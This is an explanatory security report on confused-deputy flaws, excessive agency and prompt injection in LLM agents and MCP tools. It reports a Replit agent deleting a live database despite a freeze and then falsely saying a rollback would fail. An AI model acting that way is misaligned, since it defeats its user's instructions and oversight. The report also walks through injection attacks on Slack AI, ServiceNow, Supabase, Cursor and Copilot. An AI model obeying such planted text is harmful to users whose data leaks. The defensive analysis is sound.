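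The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and no way to specify which one it was using. The code that saved the debugging information was correct when written, but became dangerous when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

Tymshare's repair let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could request the debugging file on the customer's authority, and the operating system would deny access if the customer had no right to the file. Some programs needed more than two authorities, and Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a file name, and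 a customer without access to the bills could not give it a capability for them.

### Why a model is "inherently confusable"

Hardy's example helps explain why David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", unlike a classical confused deputy, which developers can fix. The compiler in Hardy's example has separate code for statistics and debugging information, so its programmer knows whose authority each piece should use.

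Suppose the office assistant has read an employee's question, an email from O'Reilly and an email from Jones, and then requests O'Reilly's sales record. All three texts may have influenced that tool call, and no separate code handles each person's wishes, so the program has no reliable way to determine whose authority to apply. It could prompt the model for the answer, but an attacker's text could influence that answer too. Capabilities would limit what the assistant can reach, but if it has capabilities for both reading the sales record and sending email, the model's output still determines how it combines them.

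David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule comes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. If the information comes from several people, the safe reading is that the model keeps only the privileges they all share. O'Reilly and Jones may not see each other's records, so after reading both emails, the assistant could not open either customer's records or answer the question about how much complaining customers spend.

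A program could be less strict if it knew which text had led to a request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, proposes checking every tool call against two things: who has passed authority to whom, and where each piece of content came from and may go. Login systems already deal with the first, but the second is much harder to track with a model.

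Researchers also disagree about what counts as a confused deputy in an agent. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the term when an agent opens something that its own user could not. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it when planted text makes an agent use legitimate authority for an attacker's purpose. Checking the user's permissions can prevent the first problem but not the second.

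### A stranger's text with the user's rights

Slack is a workplace chat service, and Slack AI answers questions about its messages. It searches the user's private channels and every public channel in the workspace, including those the user has never joined. In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* showed how someone with an ordinary account could exploit this search.

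In the demonstration, a developer had saved an API key (a password used by programs) in a private channel with no other members. The attacker posted instructions in a public channel whose only member was the attacker. When the developer asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both messages and followed the attacker's instructions. Its answer contained a link that would send the key to the attacker if the developer clicked it.

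No access check failed, because the developer could read both messages and Slack AI searched on the developer's behalf. The attack depended on manipulating the model, as EchoLeak did. It would have been hard to trace because the answer cited only the private message as its source.

Slack at first found the evidence insufficient and replied that all members could search public channels by design. That was true, but PromptArmor's complaint was that a public message could be used to expose a private one. PromptArmor published its findings on August 20, and Slack released a patch the same day. Slack (2024) described the circumstances as "very limited and specific" and said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data without permission. It did not explain what the patch changed.

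Slack AI had also begun reading uploaded files on August 14. PromptArmor thought text planted in a document would very likely work too, in which case the attacker might not need a Slack account. It did not confirm this because it had tested Slack AI before the change.

### ServiceNow's agents recruit one another

An agent can also pass a stranger's text on to a more powerful agent. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT requests, and its Now Assist agents can find each other and share tasks. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni had built an attack that uses this feature.

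Costello created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and had that user file one with planted text. An administrator then had an agent work on the ticket. The agent's job was to read and categorise tickets, but the planted text led it to recruit a second agent that could edit records, which copied a confidential ticket into the user's ticket, where the user could read it. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role. This is privilege escalation in the plainest sense, because the user would keep that role after the agent had finished.

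AppOmni calls the attack second-order prompt injection. The term has a precedent in SQL injection, where a program may store an attacker's text safely and then run it as part of a later query.

The attack required fooling the agents, which worked even with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection on. By default, the agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the task, not those of the user who had written the ticket, so an access check on the administrator would have passed.

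Costello nevertheless said that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI", because the default settings put agents in the same team and let them find one another. ServiceNow confirmed that it intended this behaviour, and it clarified its documentation. Costello's main advice is to put powerful agents in separate teams and have a person review sensitive actions.

### An account with more rights than the task

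*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives an example that involves no planted text. An employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salary. If R is the set of permitted pairs of users and resources, the problem is:

(employee, personnel database) ∉ R, but (agent, personnel database) ∈ R

The agent answers using its own account, so the employee sees the salaries. The model did what its user asked, and nobody tricked it. The surrounding program should check whether the employee is allowed to see the salaries.

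The same flaw occurs in software without a model. GitLab, a service that companies use to store and review code, can display tasks from Jira. GCVE's *CVE-2026-3160* (2026) records that logged-in users could see Jira tasks outside the projects chosen for display, because GitLab's filter changed only what appeared on the page. The record classifies this as a confused deputy and does not mention AI.

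An over-privileged account becomes more dangerous when the model using it also reads text from strangers. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, July 2025) discusses a demonstration of this by the security firm General Analysis. Supabase provides databases for application developers, and its MCP server connects those databases to AI tools. In the demonstration, a developer asked the coding assistant Cursor to list recent support tickets.

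Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* sets out what each person could do:

- The customer could file a ticket and add messages to it.
- Support staff could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables.
- The developer's assistant used an account called service_role, which is exempt from row-level security and could run any query on any table.

Planted text in a customer's ticket led the assistant to copy a private table of access tokens into that ticket, where the customer could read them.

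To carry out the attack, the customer had to trick the model, because they had no other way to direct the assistant. But the assistant needed only the support role to list tickets. If it had used that role, the database would have blocked access to the token table, regardless of the model's output.

Supabase is a less clear example than the salary request. The assistant's account had far more rights than the customer had or the task required, but the developer using the assistant may well have had full access too. If so, switching to the developer's own credentials would have changed nothing.

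Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported a leak of this kind. It disputed that its server bypassed row-level security, but acknowledged that the server had run with higher privileges. The objection is correct about the database, which applied its rules properly, but the account was exempt from those rules, so they would not have protected anyone whose tokens were in the table.

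Supabase had already tried adding warnings to query results and using models to detect dangerous content. It found that these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it, and now advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data (the data of a live application). It also recommends read-only mode as the default for the hosted server it has since launched. Read-only mode would have stopped the assistant from writing the tokens into the ticket, but the assistant could still have read them and might have leaked them through another tool.

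### Commands under another user's name

On October 13, 2026, GitLab disclosed a flaw (CVE-2026-96893, severity 7.3) that let a logged-in user insert text into an AI agent's instructions. According to GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the inserted text could have triggered commands that GitLab attributed to other users. Mert Coskuner, a GitLab employee, found the flaw, and GitLab fixed it in versions 19.2.8, 19.3.5 and 19.4.2. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation.

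GitLab has published few details, so "attributed to" could mean either that the commands were only logged under the wrong person's name or that they also ran with that person's permissions. GitLab rated the possible harm to confidentiality and integrity as high, which suggests the problem went beyond the logs.

This attack seems to have had two steps. GitLab traces the flaw to code that assembled the agent's conversation without neutralising special elements in a user's text. This seems similar to the unescaped apostrophe in O'Reilly, and developers can fix it the same way. The inserted text then had to influence the agent, which probably meant misleading a model.

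Companies use attribution to decide who is responsible for a change and who may approve it. When one of GitLab's agents proposes a change to a company's code, GitLab names the person who started the agent as the author. GitLab's *Composite identity* justifies this by arguing that prompting an AI to write code is equivalent to writing it. This is reasonable if that person wrote the instructions, but not if a colleague's text replaced them.

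### Dialogflow CX and escalation without a deputy

Google's Dialogflow CX lets developers build chatbots and add their own Python code to them. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes how someone with permission to edit one chatbot could take control of others in the same customer's project.

Within a project, all the chatbots that used custom Python ran it in one shared environment managed by Google. Code in that environment had enough privileges to change system files, including the program that ran every chatbot's Python. An attacker who replaced that program could read live conversations and make the chatbots ask people for their passwords.

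The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attacker had to have editing rights already, so the realistic threats were a malicious employee and a stolen developer account. The customer might not have noticed an attack from either, because Google's logs did not record the replacement.

The attacker's own code had too much power. It could send messages that looked as though the model had written them, so nobody had to fool a model. This was not a confused deputy attack in Hardy's sense, because the attacker did not need to get a more powerful program to do anything. The conventional remedy is to give each chatbot a separate environment and prevent its code from changing system files.

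Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished the work in June, and Varonis knew of no exploitation before then. The researchers also found that custom code could get a token from the environment's metadata service. The token belonged to a Google account with few privileges, but it would have become more useful if Google had given that account more access.

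### What passing on the user's credentials repairs

The usual remedy for an over-privileged account is to make the program act with the rights of the person using it. Suppose the office assistant has its own account that can open every file. The finance director is allowed to read the payroll, but the intern is not. A customer has sent both of them an email with planted text that leads the model to look for the payroll.

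The table compares three ways to decide which files the assistant can open. The last column applies the rule that David C recommends.

| Situation | Assistant's own account | The employee's rights | Rights drop to those of the text's author |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intern asks for the payroll | Opens it | Refuses | Refuses |
| The intern's assistant reads the planted email | Opens the payroll | Refuses | Refuses |
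| The director's assistant reads the planted email | Opens the payroll | Opens the payroll | Refuses |
| The director asks for O'Reilly's sales after the assistant reads O'Reilly's complaint | Opens the record | Opens the record | Refuses |

Giving the assistant only the employee's rights completely solves the problem of the intern's direct request. It also limits the damage when the intern's assistant reads the planted email, because the email cannot lead the model to anything the intern isn't allowed to open. It doesn't protect the director, because the file server receives a valid request from someone who is allowed to read the payroll, just as Slack AI searched a private channel for someone who belonged to it. Limiting the assistant to the author's rights protects the director but also blocks the legitimate question about O'Reilly.

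GitLab uses a stricter version of the employee's-rights approach, which it calls composite identity. It checks every request and refuses unless both the agent and the person instructing it have access (GitLab, 2025). If the office assistant worked this way, the company could block the assistant's account from the payroll. The planted email would then fail even when the director's assistant read it. The director would have to open the payroll by hand, which seems a minor inconvenience.

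GitLab's composite identity does not cover its Agentic Chat or tasks that run on a schedule. A scheduled task has no human user whose rights could limit it, so the only limit is the role of its service account. An office assistant that prepared a report every night would have the same problem, and its developer would need to give that job its own account with narrow permissions.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids MCP servers from passing on a user's authority by simply forwarding the token from the user's login to the next service. That service might treat the token as already checked, or the request as the server's own, which can create another confused deputy. An MCP server should instead check that each token it receives was issued for it.

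Even a program that uses the right user's credentials can accept the details of a request from the model without checking them. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined LangChain, LlamaIndex and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let developers limit which tools or actions an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the values the model supplies are permitted. An agent with a refund tool could therefore send a correctly formatted refund to an attacker's account.

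Mellafe Zuvic built a program called ScopeGate to make that check. In one test, the model's output requested a change to the account that receives a merchant's payments. LangChain made the change by default, but ScopeGate blocked it because the new account was not on the merchant's approved list. ScopeGate also blocked 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, and another 29 from a model that was shown why its earlier attempts had failed. Mellafe Zuvic found and fixed an ordinary programming mistake in an early version, which had accepted "not a number" as an amount of money.

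The approved list has to come from a source the model cannot change, or planted text could lead the model to add an account to it. With this check, the finance director's assistant could pay only approved suppliers, even though the director's credentials allow payments to anyone. An approved supplier could still get paid too early by putting an instruction in an email, and neither the credentials nor the list would reveal the problem.

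## Tool permissions: what an agent may do and who approves it

A supplier's email could get a finance director's AI assistant to pay a bill early. The weakness is that the assistant can make the payment in response to an email without asking anyone for approval. This isn't privilege escalation, because the assistant is already allowed to pay approved suppliers.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from a model lead to damaging actions, whatever caused the output. The cause can be an attacker's planted text, a compromised tool or another agent, or a mistake by the model itself.

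OWASP traces the flaw to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy, and often to more than one of them. Suppose the office assistant's only job is to summarise the complaints in one employee's mailbox:

| Root cause | What it looks like in the assistant | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | The mail tool can send and delete messages as well as read them | Use a tool that can only read |
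| Excessive permissions | The tool's account can open every mailbox in the company | Limit the account to this employee's mailbox |
| Excessive autonomy | The assistant replies to customers without asking | Show the employee each reply before it goes out |

Each fix is incomplete on its own. A read-only tool that still uses the original account can read the director's mail, and a tool limited to one mailbox can still delete every message in it.

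Excessive permissions are the oldest part of the problem, and MITRE's catalogue covers them under execution with unnecessary privileges (CWE-250). The entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE-250*, recommends least privilege and, where possible, separate accounts that each serve a single task. It adds that database applications rarely need to run as the administrator. All of this applies to the mail account. Radical Notion's *CWE-250* counts 366 recorded vulnerabilities with this cause, only one of which is in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws.

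Autonomy fits CWE-250 less well. In ordinary software, a developer decides in advance when the program deletes something, and usually a person has to click a button first. An agent decides what to delete and when while it runs. If its job includes deleting junk mail, then permission to delete is the minimum it needs, but it may still delete the wrong messages.

Excessive agency occurs when the owner gives an agent too much access, whereas privilege escalation involves someone gaining access the owner did not grant. With excessive agency, the logs contain only permitted actions and a stricter access check would not block any of them, so the owner has to reduce the agent's permissions.

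### A deleted database and no attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose service writes and hosts software. Lemkin had declared a freeze and instructed the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then reported incorrectly that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data.

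The agent had direct access to the live database and permission to delete it, and the freeze existed only as a sentence in the prompt. The agent destroyed records without anyone having planted malicious instructions. The flaw would remain if a form replaced the model, because an inexperienced employee who typed the same command would have destroyed the same records.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones and promised a mode in which the agent could plan changes without making them. The separation is the stronger measure because it works for every command, including ones nobody thought to forbid. Someone still has to apply finished changes to the live database, but a person then has only one step to review instead of hundreds.

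### Tool servers that anyone can call

Companies also give access to people they never meant to serve. An MCP server often stores a credential for the system behind it, such as the password to a customer database, and uses it to handle callers' requests. If the server does not make callers log in, anyone who can reach it can use the access that credential provides.

*The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that 80% of cloud environments contain MCP and that about one in six of those exposes at least one server to the internet, or roughly 13% of all environments. SiliconANGLE (2026) gave a much lower figure, 5% of environments, from a Wiz report in April. Wiz does not explain the difference. Companies may have put many more servers online, or Wiz may have changed how it counts.

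Exposure alone isn't a leak. Of the exposed servers:

- about 70% gave an anonymous caller the full list of their tools;
- about 42% returned real data when the researchers called a tool;
- about 10% exposed a sensitive system.

Many servers allow anonymous use by design, for example to publish documentation, so the 10% is a better measure of the danger than the 42%. Wiz found one server that returned a named person's retirement balance and another that returned an organisation's complete list of known security weaknesses in its software. Other servers offered tools for changing customer records or sending a message to a whole group of people. Wiz did not try these tools, to avoid doing damage, so some might have rejected the request.

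The first widely used version of MCP had no way to authenticate callers. The standard added one in March 2025, but nearly all the exposed servers still ran the original version. Missing authentication is a conventional flaw, and companies have left databases open to the internet in the same way for years. MCP makes open servers easier to exploit, because each one describes its own tools and a single client program can talk to all of them.

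In a few cases, a model made the problem worse because the server offered, as one of its tools, an agent that could run operating-system commands. The model was then the only control on what a stranger could do. One such agent refused a direct request for credentials but supplied them when the researchers reworded it, and a login would have blocked both requests.

These calls are hard to spot afterwards because the server sends the same kind of request with the same credential as always, and no login fails. Wiz therefore recommends preventing them by requiring callers to log in and restricting the stored credential. If somebody forgets the login requirement, a stranger still gets only the access the restricted account has.

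### Instructions that arrive with a tool or a project

Requiring a login does not protect against a malicious server. Every MCP server describes its tools, and the host adds these descriptions to the model's input so that the model can choose between tools. In April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* showed that a description can contain planted instructions, a form of indirect prompt injection it called tool poisoning. The user may have no chance to notice the instructions, because many hosts show a shortened description or none.

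Invariant Labs tested this attack on the coding assistant Cursor with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. When the agent used the tool, it also read the user's private keys and a file of credentials for other services, and passed them to the tool as an extra input. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval box did not show the whole input, so the keys were not visible.

The researchers then connected Cursor to a trusted email server alongside the malicious one. The malicious tool's description changed how the model used the email tool, and the agent sent every email to the attacker's address even though the user had named another recipient. The malicious tool never had to run, and an engineer inspecting the email server would have found nothing wrong with it.

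What an attacker gains from tool poisoning depends on where the malicious server runs. A server installed on the user's machine runs with the user's rights, so, like any malicious download, it could read the private keys without involving a model. A server hosted elsewhere has no such access and can get the files only through the agent. The second experiment is more troubling because neither kind of server could normally redirect another server's email.

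Approving a server at installation gives limited protection because the server can change its tool descriptions later. Invariant Labs recommends that the host record a fingerprint of the approved description and check it before each use. This check detects changes but not a description that was malicious from the start, so the firm also wants hosts to show users the full text. Few people will read 40 tool descriptions in full, but a company could have one engineer read them once and then pin the approved versions for everyone.

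Software projects can also carry instructions for an agent. Eclipse Theia is an open-source platform for building code editors, which can include AI agents. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-46580 Detail*, versions before 1.71.0 automatically loaded prompt files from any project the user opened, and these files could replace the agent's system prompt, the instructions that normally come from the editor's maker. Anyone could therefore write those instructions by getting a developer to open a project that contained such files.

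Windows once did much the same thing. It ran a program from a CD or USB stick as soon as the user inserted it, which helped the Conficker worm spread from 2008. Microsoft turned the feature off for USB sticks in 2011. In both cases, the software acted on the contents when the user only wanted to see them.

The old remedy of not loading such files until the user has said that the project is trustworthy also applies here, but it is a little weaker. A prompt file is ordinary prose, so a scanner that looks for malicious code may miss it. An agent that ignores the prompt files will also still read the project's documentation as it works, and text planted there can influence it too, though without the status of a system prompt.

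### Approval steps that planted text could get around

The usual safeguard against excessive autonomy is to ask a person before each risky action, but this approval step can fail. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* describes a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, disclosed in August 2025. Copilot could change project files without the user's approval, and planted text could exploit this to run code on the user's machine. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, gives the flaw a severity score of 7.8 and classifies it only as command injection.

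A year later, AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source toolkit for building agents, that let planted text make those agents run commands without the operator's approval. Amazon fixed the flaw on August 3. Three weeks later, AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) reported a similar one in another tool from the same package. Since the second fix, that tool has taken its approval setting only from the operator.

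Letting a model's output decide whether an action needs approval is partly a conventional design flaw. A payment form that let the customer tick a box marked "no signature required" would be badly designed whether or not a model filled it in. Developers can fix this part of the flaw completely by ensuring that nothing the model writes can affect whether approval is requested.

Theia had another problem that user approval might have reduced. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-82217* (2026) records that in versions from 1.73.0 until 1.75.0, the agent's file tools did not check that a file belonged to the open project. Planted text could lead the agent to change or delete files elsewhere on the machine, and in agent mode no confirmation box appeared. With a confirmation box, a user who noticed the wrong location could have stopped the change, but a check in the code refuses every change outside the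 project without relying on the user.

### What people catch, and why they stop reading

In Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google advises app developers to restrict an agent's tools and require human approval for all high-impact operations. Approval is most useful when the action is rare, the person can see exactly what will happen, and a bad request is easy to recognize. A dialog box asking Lemkin to confirm the deletion of a live database during a freeze would have met all three conditions.

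Other harmful requests look legitimate to the person approving them. When the office assistant copies a false account number from a forged invoice, the employee sees the right supplier and a plausible amount, and is unlikely to remember the supplier's real account number. The employee would probably approve the payment, but checking it against a list of approved accounts, as ScopeGate does, would catch the false number. Cursor's approval box failed for a simpler reason, because it left out the part of the request that the user needed to see.

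People also understandably learn to click without reading when they face too many requests. Suppose the assistant makes a dozen tool calls for each question, and an employee asks 20 questions a day. The employee would see 240 approval boxes a day, and reading each one properly for ten seconds would take 40 minutes. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, the employee will see one about every 42 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones.

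There are few measurements of how users handle permission requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of them. This doesn't necessarily mean that users approved carelessly, because most of what a coding agent asks to do should be approved, and the figure doesn't show how many requests users had read. The company also found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had apparently stopped approving each step and were watching the agent work instead, which is a reasonable way to supervise changes they can undo but doesn't help once the agent has sent an email.

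It is better for an agent to ask for approval only before actions that are hard to reverse. If the office assistant asked only before sending, deleting or paying, the 240 approval boxes might fall to 20. But it would then read private files without asking, so this works only if it can't send their contents out without approval. EchoLeak showed that data can leak through an image address. Rules that stop an agent from combining certain abilities can help prevent such leaks.

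When a scheduled task runs, such as the assistant's nightly report, nobody is available to approve its actions, so it must either wait until someone arrives at work or rely on the narrow permissions of its own account.

### The Binance theft

An approval box also works only if the person clicking it is the employee. On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the company said they had been working from its engineers' computers.

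Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives Binance's account of the attack. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for the exchange's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and staged several rounds of interviews for a company that did not exist, ending with a coding test that contained malware.

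On October 20 the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others. By November 3, companies and authorities had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

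Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other elements as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad deployment permission, and says that none of them needed a model. Segal also thinks this is the first large incident in which an attacker is publicly known to have used the victim's own AI tools. The list is good support for the claim that only the AI tool was new. It also shows that the over-broad permission, the classic weakness, was in a part of the attack that had nothing to do with AI.

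Binance has not explained how the attackers misused the tool. They may have tricked its model, or they may have opened the tool as the engineer and requested something the engineer was allowed to request. In the second case, resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference. If a confirmation box had appeared on that computer, the attackers could have approved the request themselves.

Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, said on November 28 that the company had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report that cites Yahoo Finance, says Yi He acknowledged that overly broad access granted for internal AI tools may have contributed to the theft. The same report says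 nobody has yet established the final technical cause.

Binance now plans to give employees only the information their jobs require, add sandboxes on company devices that raise an alert when they detect danger, and have three outside firms conduct audits. Narrower access would have been useful under either explanation, because an attacker using an engineer's computer can use a tool's permissions as easily as the engineer can.

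## What advisories and incident records show

Individual cases such as the Binance theft show what can go wrong, but not how often each kind of flaw occurs. To estimate this, researchers have counted entries in public registers, read security advisories in bulk and scanned published code. Their results depend heavily on where they looked and how they labelled what they found.

### Two studies of open-source software

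GitHub publishes advisories about vulnerable open-source packages. Each lists the package, the affected versions, the severity and usually one or more weakness types from MITRE's catalogue. Shifat and colleagues searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "langchain" and "mcp", and found 295.

The 295 advisories contained 99 weakness types, none of which was a new kind of coding mistake specific to language models. Code injection was the most common, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. Operating-system command injection and cross-site scripting had 19 each, path traversal 18 and SQL injection 11. All of these except SQL injection are among the 13 general weaknesses in MITRE's AI view.

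This result arises partly because developers pick a type from an existing catalogue, so their advisories can't easily reveal a type that the catalogue lacks. But the catalogue had an entry for prompt injection throughout the period, and that entry was not among the ten most frequent.

Shifat and colleagues then set aside 35 advisories about packages that had little to do with language models, and drew 100 at random from the other 260. Two of the researchers labelled each one by hand with the risks in OWASP's 2025 list:

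| OWASP risk | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption (exhausting resources or running up costs) | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Weaknesses in stored embeddings | 1 |

The numbers add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories received several labels. Of the 18 advisories labeled as prompt injection, 13 also involved improper output handling, excessive agency or both. In those 13, the planted text did its damage through a program that used the model's output without proper checks or gave the model too much power.

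OWASP uses "supply chain" for risks from compromised models, data, tools or dependencies (the packages a program is built on). GitHub's advisories are about such packages, so the supply chain count of 44 was likely to be high whatever the state of AI security.

An earlier study, *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), reached similar conclusions from different records. It analysed 529 vulnerabilities from January 2023 to October 2024 in 75 projects, ranging from software for training models to chat interfaces. The largest group, 242, came from poor control over resources such as files and network connections. More than half of these were path traversal, in which a program follows a file path out of the folder it should stay in. Another 133 were injection flaws, and 65 were failures of access control. Only 28, about 5%, were filed as a failure to validate a generative model's output.

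Path traversal is the most common flaw in this study and injection in the other, probably because different people were looking for flaws in different places. Of the 597 records that Wang and colleagues considered, 397 came from huntr, a site that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI software. Four projects account for a third of the 529 records in the final set. A project with 49 recorded vulnerabilities may have been written carelessly, or more people who know how to find flaws may have examined it.

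Developers had fixed 300 of the vulnerabilities in the study, but 24 of the fixes were ineffective and led to 34 further vulnerabilities. In one case, the developers of LlamaIndex tried to stop dangerous generated code by rejecting any that contained certain characters, but an attacker could write code without them.

### How an advisory can omit the model

A GitHub advisory has no field for whether a language model was involved. Suppose the office assistant puts a file name into a shell command without neutralising special characters. In one version of the program, an employee types the name. In another, the model supplies it, and a customer's email can lead the model to supply a harmful one. The developer would correctly file both flaws under operating-system command injection, because the same fix works for both. But anyone who counts advisories by weakness type will not learn that the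 second flaw could be exploited by email.

Shifat and colleagues found this pattern in an advisory. An attacker's prompt could influence the values the model supplied for a tool call, and the program passed those values to a component that executed them. MITRE's record of the GitHub Copilot flaw that let planted text run code is another example, since it lists only command injection.

Reading advisories by hand can identify some of these routes, but the researchers' apparent misreading of the spacy-llm flaw suggests that it isn't reliable. Their labels agreed closely before they discussed them, which shows that they applied the categories consistently but not that they traced every attack correctly.

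CWE-1427, the catalogue's entry for prompt injection, is of little help for counting such vulnerabilities. As of mid-November 2026, two years after MITRE created the entry, GCVE listed only 29 vulnerabilities under it. The number is low partly because MITRE tells people who file records that indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking may belong under a different weakness. The count therefore leaves out many of the attacks that worry security teams most.

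The 29 also include some minor problems. The newest, rated 4.3 out of 10 for severity, let a logged-in user make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded a proof of concept but no attack for this flaw and for the next most recent, which was in a coding tool.

### OWASP's 2026 ranking

OWASP based its earlier lists of the top risks for language-model applications on practitioners' judgement. For the list it published in August 2026, it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. According to ReversingLabs, OWASP built classifiers to process the incidents, and 6,639 had enough detail to categorise.

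Votes by practitioners still count for three-quarters of the ranking and incidents for one-quarter. OWASP's reason is that a single unusual year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of people. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes where the two agreed and where they did not:

| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Votes compared with incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten by incidents |
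| Disclosure of sensitive information | 2 | 2 | Full agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top by incidents |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Not reported |

Prompt injection's first place owes a lot to the method. If OWASP had averaged the two positions, a risk that came second on both would score 2. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best by incidents, so it would score at least

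¾ × 1 + ¼ × 11 = 3.5

and lose first place to the disclosure of sensitive information. OWASP must have combined the two in some other way, perhaps by using the size of each risk's vote. Either way, first place reflects what practitioners fear more than what the incidents contain.

The rise of excessive agency is better supported, because it appears in both the votes and the incidents. It also fits the change in what people build. Many of the applications practitioners had in mind in 2024 were chat windows, but by 2026 agents that edit files and send email were common.

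Improper output handling includes most of the classic injection and scripting flaws in applications that trust a model's text. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says the category fell to tenth because the risks above it became more urgent, not because developers have dealt with the flaws. OWASP also widened the category to cover terminals that act on special characters in a model's output, and programs that automatically load outside images or other resources, which was how EchoLeak sent data out.

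A rank can't show whether the number of such flaws rose or fell. It also depends on which category OWASP assigns to an attack like EchoLeak, which involved prompt injection, unsafe output and the disclosure of sensitive information.

### Why so few incidents count as prompt injection

OWASP attributes the low number to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Another possible explanation is that prompt injection causes less harm than practitioners expect.

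The number of successful attacks doesn't show whether defences are working or attackers are rarely trying. One hundred attacks succeed if attackers make 10,000 attempts and defences stop 99% of them, or if attackers make only 100 attempts and nothing stops them. A database of incidents would look the same in both cases. Researchers could tell them apart only if companies published how many attacks they block.

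SQL injection still ranks second on MITRE's list after more than 20 years of effort to prevent it, which counts against the defense effect. Vulnerability databases include flaws that people discover, whether or not attackers use them, so a flaw that many people look for tends to produce more records.

The explanation is also hard to reconcile with a statement by Steve Wilson, an OWASP leader who founded the project behind the list. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their prompt injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, more attacks should be getting through.

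The main evidence for the rival reading is that nobody is known to have lost data through EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch or ReLeak. Criminals may have little reason to write a persuasive email if they can find a server that requires no login. But these four attacks are hard to notice, so the lack of known victims is weak evidence that little happened.

Differences in labelling probably explain more than either theory. When Shifat and colleagues read advisories by hand and allowed several labels each, prompt injection came third. In OWASP's data, which classifiers sorted, it would not make the top ten. Different sources and methods can explain why two collections of recent public records disagree this much, but stronger defences cannot. OWASP's database of AI harms, for instance, would include more cases of misinformation than GitHub's advisories do. And if the classifiers assigned one category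 per incident, they may have counted an attack that began with planted text and ended in command injection only as command injection.

### Scans of MCP servers

TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* searched the code of 9,695 MCP servers for unreported flaws and found problems in 5,832. It set aside 3,573 servers whose only problem was missing authentication, which left 2,259 with 4,982 issues. Missing authentication was again the most common, at 2,054, followed by access to arbitrary files (880), denial of service (490), command injection (476) and SSRF (422). Popular servers and those with a verification badge had about as many issues per server as the rest.

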